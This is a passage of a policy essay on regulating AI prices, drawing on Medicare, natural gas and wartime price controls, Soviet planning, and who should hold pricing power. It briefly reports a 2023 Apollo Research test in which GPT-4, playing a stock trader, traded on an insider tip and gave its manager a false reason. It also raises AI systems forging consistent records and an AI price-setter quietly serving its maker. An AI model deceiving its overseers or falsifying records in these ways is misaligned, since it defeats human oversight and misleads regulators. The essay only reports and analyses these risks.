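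The four introductory prices were temporary by design, with the longest running to March 2027. Agencies can also lose access to a product. In February 2026, about six months into Anthropic's offer, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to lift its limits on some military uses. An agency that had come to depend on them faced the cost of switching, even though the price was still $1.

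In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That figure limits the department's total spending with each company, but doesn't cap the price of a token or a subscription.

### Four ways to arrive at a price

| | Who sets the price | On what evidence | For which unit | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, eye exam | Medicare officials | Comparison with the practice costs of another service | One exam | Yearly |
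| Medicare, hospital software | Medicare officials | The company's price, then hospital bills | One analysis, or one patient's stay | Yearly; extra payments end after two or three years |
| Chinese tokens | Sellers, some of them state-owned | Competition and the sellers' own costs | Tokens, or a monthly package | When the seller chooses |
| US agency deals | The company and the government, by negotiation | The company's usual price and its hopes of later sales | One agency | When the deal ends |

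Only Medicare's prices are fully administered, and it publishes its reasoning, so outsiders can see that the eye exam's price was based on a contact lens. But its record is not a good test of price ceilings on AI. The eye exam is a tiny part of Medicare's spending, and private insurers pay their own rates for it, so a developer that found the Medicare price too low could still sell to everyone else. The record is also too short to show whether low payments discourage new medical software, and claims data can't include products that companies decided not to build. China's record isn't a good test either, because its rules are only months old and usage grew while prices were unregulated.

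Medicare's most useful lesson may be its choice of the eye exam as the unit to price. Medicare revises its prices once a year, which would be far too slow for tokens, but an eye exam is steadier. If the developer switches to a model that needs a tenth of the computing, the patient gets the same service and the clinic still collects $45. The developer keeps the saving until Medicare notices, and Medicare has no routine way of noticing because its formula never counted the computing.

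## Could one authority, or an AI system, set millions of prices?

Medicare revises its prices for roughly 10,000 doctors' services once a year, but an authority that priced everything AI made would have to set millions. The closest records come from American natural gas, the wartime Office of Price Administration (OPA) and the Soviet Union.

### Gas producers, one at a time

In 1954 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Phillips Petroleum, that the Federal Power Commission had to regulate the prices producers charged interstate pipelines for natural gas. The Commission already set pipeline rates from each company's costs, and it tried to do the same for producers. By 1960, according to a 1968 Supreme Court decision, 3,372 producers had 11,091 rate schedules on file.

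In September 1960 the Federal Power Commission announced that its staff would need 13 years to clear 2,313 pending natural gas producer cases, and that another 6,500 would arrive in that time. It would close about 180 cases a year while 500 came in. Even with three times the staff, it expected not to catch up until 2043. Landis (1960) repeated the projection to John F. Kennedy in *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* and called the Commission the government's outstanding example of "the breakdown of the administrative process".

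The delay was expensive. One Phillips rate case took 82 days of hearings and involved 76 lawyers. Producers could usually charge their new prices while they waited, but had to refund any excess later. By 1960 about $500 million depended on unfinished cases, and Landis doubted that customers would ever see the refunds.

Landis thought the workload was only part of the explanation. The Commission had stalled for years, hoping Congress would take the job away. It had also declined to exempt small producers, although a senator had calculated that exempting 4,191 of them would leave only about 9% of the gas unregulated. Regulating token prices would be a smaller job than regulating gas prices, since a few companies sell most of the tokens. The backlog is a better guide to what would happen if a regulator tried to work out the cost of every finished good.

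### One price for a whole region

In 1960 the Commission stopped setting prices company by company and began setting a maximum price for each producing region. In *Wisconsin v. Federal Power Commission* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that calculating each producer's costs separately was not workable. But the first regional case, for the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, was also slow. Hearings ran from 1961 to 1963 and produced more than 30,000 pages of records. The Commission decided the case in 1965, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1968.

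The new Texas ceilings were 16.5 cents per thousand cubic feet for gas from new gas wells and 14.5 cents for nearly everything else. The Commission based the higher price on the average national cost of finding and producing gas in 1960, with a 12% return. Using the same list of expenses, producers had estimated the cost at 23.24 cents and gas distributors at 15.39 cents.

A price based on average cost shuts out every producer whose costs are above average. Suppose three fields of equal size produce gas for 10, 16 and 22 cents. The average is 16 cents, so the third field closes, even if customers would pay 22. If the regulator then recalculates, the average falls to 13 cents and the second field closes too. Breyer and MacAvoy (1973), in *The Natural Gas Shortage and the Regulation of Natural Gas Producers*, argued that the Commission's methods were almost bound to keep prices too low to bring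 out enough gas. The shortages of the 1970s support their argument.

The Commission could have fixed this by setting more prices, but that would have brought back the workload. Congress moved in that direction in 1978 by creating more than 20 categories of gas, each with its own starting price and rule for increases, according to Niskanen's *Natural Gas Price Controls*, an article based on a report for gas producers.

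### Eight million items

The OPA covered far more goods than the Federal Power Commission by leaving most of the arithmetic to sellers. The 1942 freeze reached 1.8 million retailers, according to Time's *OPA Victim No. 1*. Time's *Rest in Peace* reports that by the end of the war the agency controlled the prices of about 8 million items, "from ouija boards to locomotives", and more than 235,000 volunteers worked for it at its peak.

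A local history from the La Crosse Public Library in Wisconsin puts the OPA's full-time staff at more than 60,000. The Independent Institute counts only 2,000 to 5,000 investigators, so City Journal's figure of 60,000 "enforcers" probably covers the whole staff. Even 5,000 investigators would have had 360 retailers each. Chester Bowles, who ran the OPA, said in a newspaper statement preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers that the agency would spend $185.3 million in a year, or about $1.38 per American, including 17 cents for price control. He also said that four out of five of its workers were unpaid.

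There were about 600 numbered price regulations by 1945. In November 1943 Congress called the agency's rules "illegal, absurd, useless, and conflicting", according to Duryea's *Crumbs of Judicial Relief*.

The freeze held each shop to its own prices from March 1942. A shop with no March price for an item could use the price of a similar item or its closest competitor's price. This let the government cover millions of goods in one order, but a shop with low prices in March had to keep them low, whatever the reason they had been low.

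For many goods, the OPA later used mark-up rules, which let a seller add a fixed percentage to what he had paid. The seller's profit then grows with his costs, as it did under Nixon's percentage rule. When goods are scarce and customers will pay the higher price, a shop earns more by buying from an expensive supplier than from a cheap one. An AI company that bought its computing from a partner could exploit such a rule in the same way, by paying the partner more and sharing the extra margin with it.

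### The Soviet price lists

The Soviet Union's State Committee on Prices approved roughly 200,000 prices a year in the early 1980s. Ministries and regional governments set many others. The Soviet economists Nikolai Shmelev and Vladimir Popov wrote in 1989 that the committee had 24 million prices to keep track of. At 200,000 a year, reviewing them all once would have taken 120 years.

The price lists therefore became outdated. General revisions of wholesale prices took effect in 1967 and 1982, with only partial changes in between, and the basic state price of meat hardly moved from 1962 to 1991. In one case Shmelev and Popov describe, the committee raised the price it paid for moleskins, and hunters brought in more than the fur industry could use, so pelts rotted in warehouses. The responsible ministry asked twice for a lower price, but the committee had not decided.

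Soviet officials sometimes raised prices to deal with shortages. In the late 1970s they did so for jewellery, furs, carpets, cars and imported furniture because demand exceeded what factories could make. In the announcement, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Government Raises Some Retail Prices*, they called this "a forced but necessary measure" and stressed that the increases did not affect basic goods. So some of the old prices were political choices that a larger staff would not have changed.

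### The calculation debate

Economists had argued since 1920 about whether such a system could work. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that without private ownership of factories and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices. Suppose a planner can make 1,000 chairs with 10 tonnes of steel and 200 hours of labour, or with 4 tonnes of aluminium and 300 hours. The planner can't tell which is cheaper without knowing what steel, aluminium and labour are worth in their other uses. Mises thought planners could learn this only from prices set by actual trade.

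The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for each good and tell managers to produce until the cost of one more unit equalled that price. It would then raise the price of anything in shortage and lower the price of anything in surplus.

Suppose the board prices computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, customers want 40 million hours a month and data centres offer 100 million. Each dollar off the price makes customers want 40 million more hours and data centres offer 20 million fewer, so supply and demand match at $2, at 80 million hours. If the board lowers the price by 1 cent for every million hours of surplus and raises it by 1 cent for every million hours of shortage, the price goes to $2.40, then $2.16, then $2.06, approaching $2 without the board having to ask anyone's costs. But if the board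 moves the price by 4 cents per million hours, the price goes to 60 cents and then to $3.96, further from $2 each time.

Friedrich Hayek, who had studied with Mises, doubted that a board could revise prices often enough, or price goods that a factory makes to order. His 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is local, changes constantly and often never gets put into words, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains. A shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. A market price lets them act on such knowledge without reporting it to a board. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less, though few know why.

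In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He was too optimistic about the computers of the 1960s, but the number of prices is no longer a serious obstacle. The price-tracking firm Profitero estimated in 2013 that Amazon changed more than 2.5 million prices a day. Amazon could do this because it was setting prices for its own profit, and could copy rivals' prices and watch its own sales. A public authority would have to decide on its goal, and if it set every price, it would have no rivals' prices to copy.

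### Does AI change Hayek's argument?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn unspoken local knowledge into data that a central office can use, and because it lets that office process far more data. They model a headquarters and several local managers, as in a café chain, and ask who should own the branches.

If a manager's knowledge can't leave her head, the business does better when she owns the branch, because she then has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can capture that knowledge, headquarters can own everything and coordinate it. Central ownership is then sure to be better if

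λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here N is the number of branches, K is the number that headquarters can process, and α is the value of a manager's effort without headquarters as a share of its value with headquarters. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of that effort. Suppose there are 100 branches and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process only 50 branches, λ has to be about 2.4. If AI lets it process all 100, a λ of 1.2 is enough.

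Their examples come from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one stocked. Both cases are older than modern AI, and both firms operated inside a market. Walmart's head office could see its suppliers' and competitors' prices. The model likewise covers how a firm should allocate control, not where an economy's prices would come from if one headquarters owned everything.

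Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list three limits: AI handles rare situations worse than common ones, some decisions have to happen faster than a signal can travel, and people may want humans to keep certain decisions. Their conference slides give Hitzig's affiliation as OpenAI, which would benefit if businesses centralised decisions around AI. Acemoglu (2023) also thinks AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument.

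The strongest objection to planning by AI is that people lack the incentive to cooperate with it. A planner needs people to reveal what they know, and they may gain by hiding it. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI will help with public policy, but he thinks incentives are the main obstacle to planning and that more computing power doesn't change them. He calls "digital socialism" as much of a chimera as the original kind. *Artificial intelligence and economic planning* reaches a similar conclusion but also counts computing power, data and speed as obstacles. These three obstacles look weaker than incentives, since computing power, data and speed have all improved quickly.

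Entrepreneurs don't only react to prices. They also guess that people will want something nobody sells yet, and risk money on it. Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that planners can't recreate this, whatever AI they have. This claim seems too strong if AI systems can propose and test new products themselves, but somebody would still have to decide which proposals should get the chips, and bear the loss when one failed.

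### Pricing systems in experiments

No experiment has tested an AI system that sets prices for a whole economy. The nearest ones test parts of the job.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) simulates an economy under a single planner, several planning centres, and a market whose prices respond to shortages and surpluses, much as Lange proposed. The planners receive a measure of how far their plan falls short, while the market has to adjust without one. The paper acknowledges that the systems do not yet face the same discovery problem. This is a serious limit, because Hayek's objection was that nobody could give a planner such a measure.

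In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues trained an AI system to set income taxes in a small simulated world, where characters gathered materials, traded them and built houses. The characters were also learning, so they adapted to each new tax. The system beat a standard tax formula by 16% on a score that combined equality and output. Some characters learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. Firms could similarly learn to exploit a pricing formula, although a tax is not a price.

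In a 2020 paper, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two programs set prices for competing sellers and learn by trial and error, with no way to communicate. The programs earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, and they punished each other's price cuts. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than a real market would allow. But the language models that Fish and her colleagues tested started with much more knowledge and also kept prices high.

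In 2025, one of Anthropic's Claude models ran a small store in the company's office for about a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and let staff talk it into discounts. Newer models later did much better at the same job, but a price authority's customers would try much harder than office staff to persuade it.

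### Feeding the system false data

Lange's board doesn't ask companies for their costs, so they can't mislead it by lying about them. But a company can still mislead it by changing how much it offers for sale. Suppose one company owns all the data centres in the earlier example. At $2 it sells 80 million hours for $160 million, at a cost of $40 million, and makes $120 million. If it claims that 30 million hours of its capacity are unavailable, the board sees a shortage and raises the price to $2.50. The company now sells 60 million hours for $150 million, at a cost of $10 million, and makes $140 million.

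That is the price an unregulated monopoly would choose, so the board has achieved nothing. It can do better only by checking whether the missing capacity exists. Better price-setting software wouldn't help, because it would be responding correctly to the apparent shortage. If dozens of data centres competed, an owner who held back capacity would gain much less, but the board would also be less necessary.

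A more elaborate AI system could detect such behaviour by noticing that, across the whole industry, capacity always became unavailable after a price cut. Companies would then learn to give more varied reasons. The regulator could instead get a company to reveal its costs by offering a choice of contracts, such as a price cap or repayment of its costs, but it would have to leave low-cost companies some profit.

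### Products with no price history

A system that learns from past prices has little data for pricing a new product. It can compare the product with similar ones, as Medicare did when it priced an AI eye exam like a contact lens fitting. Suppose models that score 60 on some test sell for 50 cents per million tokens and models that score 70 sell for $1. If every 10 points adds 50 cents, a new model that scores 80 should cost $1.50, but if every 10 points doubles the price, it should cost $2. Both rules fit the data equally well, and the new model may be able to do work that no test measures.

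Soviet factories took advantage of this problem. Planners measured the growth of industrial output in "unchanged" prices from 1926–27 so that inflation wouldn't distort it. For products that hadn't existed then, they had to invent a 1926–27 price, which they usually based on the high cost of early production. Suppose a factory replaced 100 tractors listed at 1,000 roubles with 100 similar tractors of a new design listed at 1,500. Its recorded output would rise by 50% although it made no more tractors. Factories therefore had a reason to keep changing their designs.

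The authority could let sellers set the price of a new product for its first year, use that year's sales to learn what customers would pay, and regulate the price afterwards. This would protect genuine inventions, but AI could redesign a product in an afternoon, so a seller could avoid regulation by always offering something less than a year old.

### If AI ran the firms

AI-run companies could report their costs more fully than today's companies do, because every purchase and decision could leave a record and a regulator's software could read all of them. The regulator could also give companies a reason to open their records. Suppose three companies have costs of 50, 70 and 90 cents per million tokens, and the regulator sets a price of 50 cents for any company that keeps its records closed. The companies with costs of 70 and 90 cents will open theirs to get a higher price. The company with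 costs of 50 cents has no reason to, but its price already matches its costs. If every price matched recorded costs, however, no company would have a reason to reduce them.

The method also fails if companies can forge the records, and AI would make forgery easier. Auditors can catch human fraudsters through mistakes, such as an invoice for a day when the supplier was closed, but an AI system could produce a million invoices that agreed with one another. Language models have also concealed things without being told to. In a 2023 test by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to improve its results. It usually traded on an illegal insider tip and then gave its manager a false reason. The test used one older model in an invented scenario, so it shows that such concealment is possible but not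 how common it would be.

The regulator's best protection would be measurements that the company doesn't control. If each chip, with its cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts and a company reports 10 million GPU-hours in a month, its electricity meter should show about 14 million kilowatt-hours. If the meter shows 10.5 million, the company probably ran only about 7.5 million hours. A meter can't show what the chips cost, though, so a company that buys them from a partner can report a false cost for the chips instead.

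## Who should hold the power to set prices?

Even with accurate meters, a regulator has to decide how much profit a company may keep and who gets chips when there aren't enough. Two officials with the same figures may decide differently if one answers to a president and the other to voters. The table roughly compares the candidates for setting prices.

| Who sets the price | What they would know about AI costs | Who can overrule or replace them | Likeliest abuse |
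|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | What witnesses and lobbyists report | Voters and courts | Favours for home industries |
| Ministry | More, if it has permanent staff | The head of government | Low prices before an election |
| Commission | Most, if it can hire engineers | Whoever appoints or elects its members | Favouring the companies it regulates |
| Court | What the two sides present | A higher court | Delay that only rich parties can afford |
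| Local board | Local needs but not costs | The agency that runs it | Favouring friends and neighbours |
| Public competitor | Its own costs | The government that owns it | Hidden subsidies |
| AI companies | Nearly everything | Shareholders | High prices, or cutting off rivals |
| AI system | Whatever data it receives | Whoever controls it | Serving its maker unnoticed |

### Legislatures and ministries

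Legislatures have the best claim to speak for the public, but they are slow. Congress set American postage itself until 1970 and kept the price of a letter at 3 cents from 1932 to 1958, while consumer prices doubled. Taxpayers covered the Post Office's losses.

A ministry can act faster, but the minister has other reasons to care about the price. In the early 1970s British ministers held down prices in the state-owned gas, electricity and rail industries to slow inflation, and the Treasury covered the losses. If a ministry did the same to private AI companies, shareholders would bear the losses and the companies would then build less.

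### Elected or appointed commissioners

Independent commissions are meant to avoid both problems. In some American states, voters elect utility commissioners, and in others the governor or the legislature appoints them, so economists can compare the results.

Besley and Coate (2003) argue in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* that when politicians appoint regulators, voters judge regulation together with everything else those politicians do. Suppose one candidate for governor promises cheaper tokens, which would save a voter $20 a year. The other takes the AI industry's donations and promises a tax cut worth $500 to her. She votes for the tax cut, so the second candidate doesn't lose her vote by siding with the industry. If the state elects its commissioners separately, token prices are the main issue in that election, and a candidate gains votes by promising to lower them.

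The evidence fits the theory. Besley summarises an earlier version of the study, which compared 40 states that kept the same method of choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997. Households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less for electricity in 1992 prices, or roughly $140 today, after allowing for differences in costs and population. According to *Oust the Louse*, earlier studies had found no consistent pattern, but the newer evidence is convincing. However, because none of the 40 states switched methods, the study can't compare a state's prices before and after a change. Voters who insist on cheap power may also be more likely to insist on electing their regulators, which could explain some of the difference.

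Elected commissions also passed less of any change in costs on to customers. If a utility's fuel bill rises by $100 million and the commission lets it recover only $60 million, shareholders lose the other $40 million. John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle found in 1995 that utilities under elected commissions had lower bond ratings, which makes borrowing more expensive. Higher borrowing costs would affect an AI company that has to replace its chips every few years sooner than they would affect a power company.

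### Federal commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The United States has no elected federal regulators, and since June 2026 its appointed ones have had much less protection from being fired by the president. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By law he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

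In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter. It held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected commissioners since 1935. Chief Justice Roberts argued that agencies free of the president often end up answering to Congress instead, and that voters need to know whom to blame. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) recounts Justice Sotomayor's warning in dissent that the ruling moves power over large parts of American life to the president.

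A federal commission that set AI prices would perform all the functions that made the FTC an executive agency under *Trump v. Slaughter*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the ruling almost certainly also covers the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity and interstate gas pipelines. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Trump v. Slaughter and Energy Industry Implications* describes the era of independent federal regulators as essentially over.

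The commissions will probably survive. In earlier cases the Court struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the law in place, so a commission would keep its staff and would still have to justify its prices to judges. But the president could replace a member over a vote, and the other members would know it. The ruling doesn't cover state commissions because they don't exercise the president's power.

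On the same day, the Court ruled five to four for Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, whom Trump had fired over allegations of mortgage fraud. Troutman Energy Report describes the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal, while *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) stresses the narrower point that the administration had not let her argue her case. The *Slaughter* opinion ties any exception for the Federal Reserve to the early national banks, which no president fully controlled, and a board that set prices for AI-made goods would have no such precedent.

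Congress has more freedom with an office that only investigates and reports. The Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Such an office could probably audit AI companies and publish an estimate of what a million tokens cost, as long as it couldn't order anyone to charge that amount.

### Courts

Judges seldom set prices, but federal judges in New York have had that power over music licences since 1950. If a broadcaster and ASCAP, which licenses songs for their writers and publishers, can't agree on a fee, a judge sets a reasonable one, relying heavily on comparable deals. The method could work for a dispute between an AI company and one large customer, such as the maker of a coding tool that needs a particular model. It would be far too slow and expensive for millions of small buyers.

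More often, courts review prices that someone else has set. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court considered how little review the Constitution requires. A federal court in Massachusetts had convicted Albert Yakus, a meat dealer, of selling beef above the wartime ceiling. He argued that Congress had given away its power to make laws by letting an official set prices. The Supreme Court disagreed because the law gave judges standards for checking the ceilings. Ceilings had to be "generally fair and equitable," and the official had to consider prices from the first half of October 1941.

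Yakus also wanted to argue at his trial that the beef ceiling was unlawful, but the law didn't allow this. A seller had 60 days to protest a ceiling to the price office and could then appeal to a special Emergency Court of Appeals, which could not suspend the ceiling while it considered the case. Yakus had not protested, so the ceiling stood. Justice Rutledge thought Congress could not make a court punish people under a rule while forbidding it to ask whether the rule was valid.

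A single court and a single deadline for challenges kept price control workable when it covered more than a million shops. The few large sellers of AI have plenty of lawyers and would not miss a 60-day deadline, but a start-up that buys tokens might. *Yakus* may not last in its present form. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote separately that the Court should return agencies' lawmaking powers to Congress. A court that agreed might ask Congress for more precise instructions than "fair and equitable".

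### Local boards

During the war, volunteers staffed more than 5,000 local OPA boards. The boards' price panels checked shops, explained the rules and called in grocers who had overcharged, but the boards rarely set the ceilings themselves. Customers could also enforce the ceilings, because the law let a buyer sue for $50 or three times the overcharge, whichever was greater.

Volunteers cost little and knew the shops, but they also knew the shopkeepers, and many board members came from local business. Black Americans had few seats, especially in the South, even though the boards decided who got extra rations.

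Anyone can check a token price online, so local volunteers would add little to enforcing price limits. They might be more useful in a shortage, when someone has to decide whether a town's hospital or its college needs the computing more.

Some local boards do set prices. New York City's mayor appoints the nine members of its Rent Guidelines Board, two to represent tenants, two to represent owners and five to represent the public. Giving seats to both sides did not make the board independent of the mayor. In 2015, after Bill de Blasio had campaigned for a rent freeze and become mayor, the board froze rents on one-year leases for the first time.

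Cities also bargain with data centre developers. Schneier and Sanders want Congress to make some federal grants to states conditional on binding agreements between cities and developers. Each agreement would include a minimum annual payment for each megawatt-hour the data centre uses. Cities would still negotiate, but they could not accept less than the minimum.

### What investors need to know

Investors want to know what will stop a government from cutting the price once they have paid for a plant. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and Britain. Very different procedures worked well as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily. Where nothing did, companies did not make long-term investments. In some countries only rigid rules could provide this restraint,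 and in others public ownership might be the only feasible arrangement.

Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* describes three cases. Before Chile sold its power companies, it passed a law that left electricity regulators little discretion, so investors could see the rules at work. Argentina sold its telephone network without building a proper regulatory system, and only three outside investors wanted to take over the companies. Jamaica wrote the rules for its telephone company into a licence that the government could not change on its own, and its courts respected contracts.

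Spiller and Sampson report in *Regulation, institutions and commitment* that Jamaican telephone service became much better. But critics complained that the telephone company had a tight monopoly with a high guaranteed return. Spiller had warned that a later government might want to renegotiate, and in 1999 the government and the company agreed to end the monopoly early.

A handful of case studies can't separate the effect of the rules from other differences between the countries. American history gives some support, though. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* describes Knittel's finding that states tended to adopt utility regulation early if they had too little generating capacity and few homes with electricity. Some of these states may have wanted regulation to reassure investors, even if it meant higher prices.

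Spiller thinks utilities are especially exposed because their equipment is useless elsewhere and their customers are mostly local voters. An AI company is less exposed in a small country because it can sell the same model everywhere and use a data centre there to serve foreign customers by cable. It would be more exposed to a price cut in its largest market, where it expects to recover most of the training cost. A rigid licence could reassure the company, but Spiller notes that rigid rules make it harder to respond to new technology, and AI would make those rules outdated much faster than Jamaica's telephones did.

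### A public competitor

A government can also sell the product itself and leave private prices alone. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company created in 1933, to be a yardstick for judging private rates. It charged households 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month and 2 cents for the next 150. A home that used 100 kilowatt-hours paid an average of 2.5 cents each, when the national average was about 5.5 cents. Commonwealth & Southern, which owned many of the neighbouring private companies, soon cut its own rates.

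It is hard to tell how much of the fall in prices was due to the TVA, since the national average also fell, to about 3.8 cents by 1940. A 2017 study by Carl Kitchens and Taylor Jaworski compared more than 15,000 American electricity markets and found that, for typical households, the gap between public and private prices was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940. They suggest that private companies kept prices down because a town could replace them with a public one. But equal prices could also mean that ownership made little difference, so the study is only weak evidence that a public yardstick holds private prices down.

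A public company's price can be a misleading yardstick for private companies. Private companies complained that the TVA had cheap federal money. Its dams also controlled floods, so officials had to choose how much of the dams' cost to charge to electricity. The hypothetical AI company with $20 billion of chips and buildings needs to charge $1.30 per million tokens if its capital costs 10%. A public company with the same equipment and government loans at 4% would need to charge only $1.18. The 12-cent gap exists because taxpayers carry the risk, and a regulator who mistook it for better management would set the private price too low.

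One argument for a public AI supplier is access. Schneier and Sanders want government to ensure fair and universal access to AI as people come to depend on it at work and at home. A public supplier would also learn what it costs to produce tokens, which regulators otherwise have to ask the companies. And it can push prices down without a legal ceiling, so it doesn't cause a shortage at private sellers.

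A public supplier's main difficulty is keeping up with commercial developers. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with open weights and openly documented training data. Apertus showed that public institutions can train a large model, but it was well behind the best commercial ones. A public supplier of ordinary models would limit the price of ordinary work but do little about the price of the most capable systems. It would also have to buy chips from the same few companies as everyone else.

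Government ownership of shares in a company is a different policy, and it would give the officials who set that company's price an incentive to set it high. If the government owned half of an AI company that raised its price by 3 cents on 10 billion batches, the Treasury's share of the extra profit would be $150 million.

### If the companies restrain themselves

Several AI companies say they exist to benefit humanity as well as their investors. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, work out what prices a company would charge if it meant this. Their formula has the same shape as Ramsey–Boiteux pricing:

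(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = M ÷ price sensitivity

A company that cares only about profit has an M of 1. Concern for the public's overall gain lowers M, because a lower price lets more people use AI. Concern for displaced workers raises M, because a higher price slows the adoption of AI and gives them time to find other work. Concern about inequality can raise or lower M, depending on whether the AI replaces poor workers or rich ones. If tokens cost 50 cents to produce and price sensitivity is 3, the price is 60 cents when M is 0.5, 75 cents when M is 1, and $1 when M is 1.5.

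Lehr and Restrepo then imagine an AI that can do one occupation's work at half the cost of a human, and repeat this for 525 American occupations. Their socially minded company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for others. The table shows their results as prices for an hour of work that used to cost $20 and now costs the AI company $10 to provide.

| What the price-setter cares about | At launch, low-paid job | At launch, high-paid job | Long run |
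|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $13.20 | $13.20 | $15.00 |
| Profit and total public gain | $11.50 | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| Profit, public gain, inequality and workers' stability | $13.30 | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| A public planner with the same social concerns | $10.70 | Under $10.10 | $10.00 |

The profit-seeking price rises over time because workers leave the occupation, at an assumed 4% a year, and the AI company faces less competition. Concern for displaced workers fades for the same reason. Inequality has surprisingly little effect on the price of low-paid work. Cashiers earn little, but their households are on average near the middle of the income distribution, so protecting their wages does little for the poorest.

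Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a powerful AI company does the most good by not using its market power, except perhaps at the very start. They also oppose taxing a monopoly's AI to protect workers, since the monopoly's high price already slows the spread of AI. The advice changes if there are several sellers. In their model, five equal competitors cut the part of M that comes from profit and public gain from 0.5 to 0.1, and concern for workers becomes the main reason to charge more than cost. Token prices in 2026 looked closer to the case with several sellers.

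The economic model has no training cost to recover, so it makes a price near marginal cost look better than it would to a developer planning its next AI model. It also leaves out catastrophic risks. The planner's low prices are weak support for government price-setting, because this planner knows every cost and has no ties to the industry. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

A company's promise to keep its prices down is also hard to check, because a price of 60 cents might come from the promise or from competition. A new chief executive could abandon the promise without telling anyone.

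### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

Governments can abuse power over prices even without a price-control law. In April 1962, U.S. Steel raised its price by $6 a ton, just after the steelworkers' union accepted a modest deal that President Kennedy's officials had encouraged. The Justice Department began a grand jury investigation, FBI agents questioned reporters before dawn, and the Defense Department moved orders to steelmakers that had not raised their prices. U.S. Steel withdrew the increase within three days. Many Americans approved, but the same methods would have worked against a company that had merely annoyed the president.

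Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Anthropic lost one customer when Trump ordered its products dropped over the company's limits on military use, but a price authority could affect all of its sales.

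Officials could also easily disguise punishment as ordinary price-setting. Cutting the allowed return from 10% to 8% on the invented company's $20 billion of capital would take away $400 million a year. Under the *Hope* standard, a court might accept either figure as reasonable, and officials could say their view of the company's risk had changed. A company friendly to the officials could get the higher return and a faster write-off of its chips.

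A private company can similarly charge a critical newspaper twice what it charges others, or refuse to serve a rival, as happened to the coding tool Windsurf. The constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, so it gives the newspaper no claim against the company. The newspaper's protection is that it can buy from someone else, which was fairly easy for businesses in 2026 but would not be if one model became much better than the rest. An equal access rule would protect customers in that case without giving anyone power over the general level of prices.

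### Handing the decision to an AI system

Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both supported keeping humans in charge. In response to the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

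Setting prices involves both completing tasks and governing. An AI system that reads a million invoices and applies a published formula is completing a task, and officials can check a sample of its results. Deciding whether chips should go first to hospitals or to the highest bidder is governing, and so is choosing between cheap tokens now and more investment later. The distinction could be hard to maintain in practice, because officials who approved every one of an AI system's 10,000 recommendations a day would be in charge only formally.

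The choice of model matters too, because the best models come from the companies whose prices the regulator would be setting. A regulator that used OpenAI's model to set OpenAI's price would have to rule out a bias that might be small and hard to find. Running two rival companies' models on the same case would help, unless both were biased towards high prices.

### Comparing the safeguards

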